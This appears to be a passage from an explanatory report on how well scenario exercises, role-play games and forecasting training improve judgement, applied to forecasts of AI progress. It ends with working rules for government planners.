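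In 2013, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf tested whether using scenarios reduces framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently, for example preferring a plan that "saves 90 of 100 jobs" to one that "loses ten". Students who used scenarios showed less of this bias and rated their decisions as better. The reduced bias is the more persuasive result, because people who have spent hours on an exercise have a reason to rate its results highly.

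Phadnis and colleagues ran their own studies with experienced people and real decisions. At three one-day workshops, transport executives, officials and other experts assessed American freight projects for the next 30 years. Each expert answered a questionnaire beforehand, worked through one scenario in the morning, and discussed all the scenarios in the afternoon.

At one scenario workshop, 198 of 285 judgements changed by the end of the day, but average confidence rose only from 81.1 to 81.4 per cent. At another, 27 experts chose how to fund 13 types of infrastructure. The share of answers favouring the least flexible option, a commitment to specific projects, fell from 65 to 50 per cent. This is the most encouraging result in the field for planners, because scenarios are meant to promote flexible plans. But these workshops had no control group either, and a day of discussion without scenarios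 might have had the same effect.

In the morning results, when experts changed their judgement of a project that suited their own scenario, 63 per cent of the changes were towards a more favourable view. When they changed their judgement of a project that their scenario made wasteful, 69 per cent were towards a less favourable one. This is partly circular, because the experts had just voted on which projects suited their scenario. Still, Phadnis and colleagues had assigned the scenarios partly at random and wanted opinions about the real next 30 years, so the experts' advice depended to some extent on which scenario they had read. If a ministry gives its staff only one vivid story about AI, their advice will probably drift towards it.

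### A randomised test of accuracy

None of these studies compared people's judgements with what later happened. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) made that comparison, using a contest sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. In the contest's first year, from September 2011 to April 2012, the researchers randomly assigned volunteers to training in scenarios, training in probability, or no training. The training took about 45 minutes. Volunteers then estimated the probability of events such as the Italian prime minister Silvio Berlusconi leaving office by the end of 2011.

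The researchers used the Brier score, which compares each probability with 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = sum of (probability − result)² over all the possible outcomes

A score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Someone who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. The imaginary expert on Canada would have scored 0.08 before the scenario exercise and 0.37 after it, because Canada stayed together.

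The table gives the average scores of volunteers who worked alone, at different stages of a question's life.

| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Scenarios | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Over the whole year, people with scenario training were more accurate than those with no training, and those with probability training were more accurate still. Probability training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence. Mellers and colleagues kept the probability training for the second year and dropped the scenario training. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that less than an hour of training against common biases improved accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent in each of four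 years.

This is the best evidence that learning to think in scenarios can improve forecasts, but the test favoured the method because the course warned volunteers against overpredicting change, telling incoherent stories and letting probabilities add up to more than one. Ordinary scenario workshops seldom do this. The questions also stayed open for only 102 days on average. A method that slightly improves forecasts for the next three months may do nothing for forecasts about 2040, or it may help more, because trends and past frequencies are less useful that far ahead.

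### Role-play about AI

In a role-play exercise, participants act as governments, companies or other groups and respond to each other's moves. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) compares ways of thinking about AI's future, including novels, expert surveys and workshops, and considers participatory methods such as role-play the most promising. These methods bring together people with different knowledge and give them a common language. Avin does not claim that any of the methods compared can reliably predict the future of AI. The comparison led to *Intelligence Rising*, a game about competition to develop advanced AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has also run role-play exercises, including one at a conference in Berkeley that Understanding AI mentions.

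Avin offers arguments for role-play, but no controlled trial has shown that these games improve judgement about AI. The best evidence comes from other subjects. In a 2002 comparison by Kesten Green, based on six real conflicts, people who only read about a conflict picked the decision the parties had actually made 28 per cent of the time. Experts in game theory did so 37 per cent of the time, and groups that acted out the conflict reached the real decision 64 per cent of the time. Acting seems to help because each side has to react to the others, and those reactions are hard to work out alone.

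That is a reason to take role-play seriously for questions such as how a rival government would respond to a pause in AI development. It is less relevant to what AI will be able to do in 2030, because the organisers have to write that into the game. The results also depend on who plays. Understanding AI reports that people who expect very powerful AI soon were much better represented than sceptics at the Berkeley conference. A game played only by people with that expectation may show more about how they think than about how governments would act.

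The games would be fairly easy to test. Organisers could randomly divide 60 officials into two groups, let one play for a day, and give the other the same background papers and a discussion. Both groups would then estimate the probability of 30 events over the following year. RAND's Washington workshop had no such comparison.

### The record of forecasts about AI

Without scenario exercises, forecasters have predicted AI progress poorly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records on political questions, underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

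| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 32 per cent | 94 per cent by September 2026 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
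| AI solves a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem (AI researchers) | About 2054 | OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one in September 2026 |

Although some developments came faster than expected, most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic output.

A different selection of forecasts gives the opposite impression, so a field's apparent record can depend on who chose the forecasts. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) follows the loudest public predictions about AI. By mid-August, only one of the five it had settled had come true. The four failures included Hinton's prediction about radiologists and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Loud predictions tend to be bold and have early dates, and one that comes true six months late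 still counts as a failure. Todd similarly found that what company leaders promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

Todd attributes the errors to often choosing a figure halfway between two trends, because it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress of the previous year would continue or fall back to the older trend. Choosing the midpoint is a sensible way to limit the error of a single forecast, but it describes a future that neither trend would produce. A planner with one scenario for each trend would have had a plan ready for what happened.

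### What can be scored in a scenario

An exploratory scenario can't be graded with a Brier score because it has neither the probability nor the clear result that the score requires. It describes what could happen, so events that turn out differently don't refute it. A long scenario is also almost certain to be wrong in some detail, whether or not it was useful. And if a ministry writes four scenarios, one will always be closest to what happens, so being closest isn't by itself evidence of good judgement.

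*AI 2027* is partly an exception because it was meant to be accurate. Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the story, while revenue has grown faster. The leading AI company in the story had annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, compared with about $65 billion for Anthropic. But *AI 2027* was set in the year its writers thought most likely, not their median year. Suppose a forecaster gives very advanced AI a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and 10 per cent in each of several later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative chance only passes 50 per cent in 2030. If very advanced AI doesn't arrive in 2027, a story set in that year will be wrong, even though the forecast behind it may have been good.

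Dated milestones are easier to judge. A scenario about hospital AI might include "by the end of 2028, a regulator in at least one European country allows AI to report chest scans without a doctor", and its writer can assign it a probability. But several milestones can be wrong for the same reason, so they are not independent tests. Todd's forecasts for the mathematics and programming tests were both far too low, probably because of one mistaken assumption about the trend.

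Judging the parts of an argument separately also helps. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated when AGI would arrive by comparing the growth of computing power with estimates of how much AGI would need. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that the report's premises have held up remarkably well, but that its central date, in the 2050s, now looks about 20 years too late. Computing power and efficiency grew faster than Cotra had assumed. Judging the report only by its date would mean rejecting an approach that mainly needed better numbers.

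Conditional forecasts come closest to what a planner wants to know. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that officials learn little from a 20 per cent chance of some event about whether their own actions would change it. In the earlier example of supplier liability, suppose a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance that most hospitals will still require a doctor's approval in 2030 if parliament passes the law, and 40 per cent if it does not. Parliament will do only one of these things, so only one forecast can be scored, and judging the forecaster fairly would take many such pairs. The 30-point gap also isn't necessarily the effect of the law, because parliament might be more likely to pass it in a country where doctors were already powerful enough to keep their role.

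Sarma and colleagues also want governments to choose in advance which events would make them reconsider their plans. One of their examples is AI completing "multiweek" software projects on its own, but they don't specify whether that means weeks for the AI or weeks for a human team. The agents that wrote a prototype operating system in 2026 took eight days, and a human team would have needed far longer, so two officials could reasonably disagree about whether AI has already done this.

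### Working rules

The evidence is thin, but it supports some fairly cheap precautions for a group such as the health ministry's planners.

1. Ask everyone for probabilities before they read a scenario, and keep the answers. Otherwise nobody can tell later what the exercise changed, and people will misremember what they thought.
2. Never hand out a single scenario. If there is time for only one, spend it on something else.
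3. Describe the dull futures in as much detail as the dramatic ones. If the probabilities add up to more than 100 per cent, go back to the original estimates instead of scaling the new ones down.
4. Estimate each step of a story separately, as a number of cases out of 100 in which the earlier steps have already happened, then multiply.
5. Show each step to somebody who does the work it describes. A few conversations with radiologists might have saved Hinton's forecast.
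6. Turn the main turning points into dated questions, and say who will decide the answers and from what records.
7. Use scenarios to look for causes, options and other people's likely reactions. For the probabilities, start from how often similar things have happened and how fast the relevant trends are moving.
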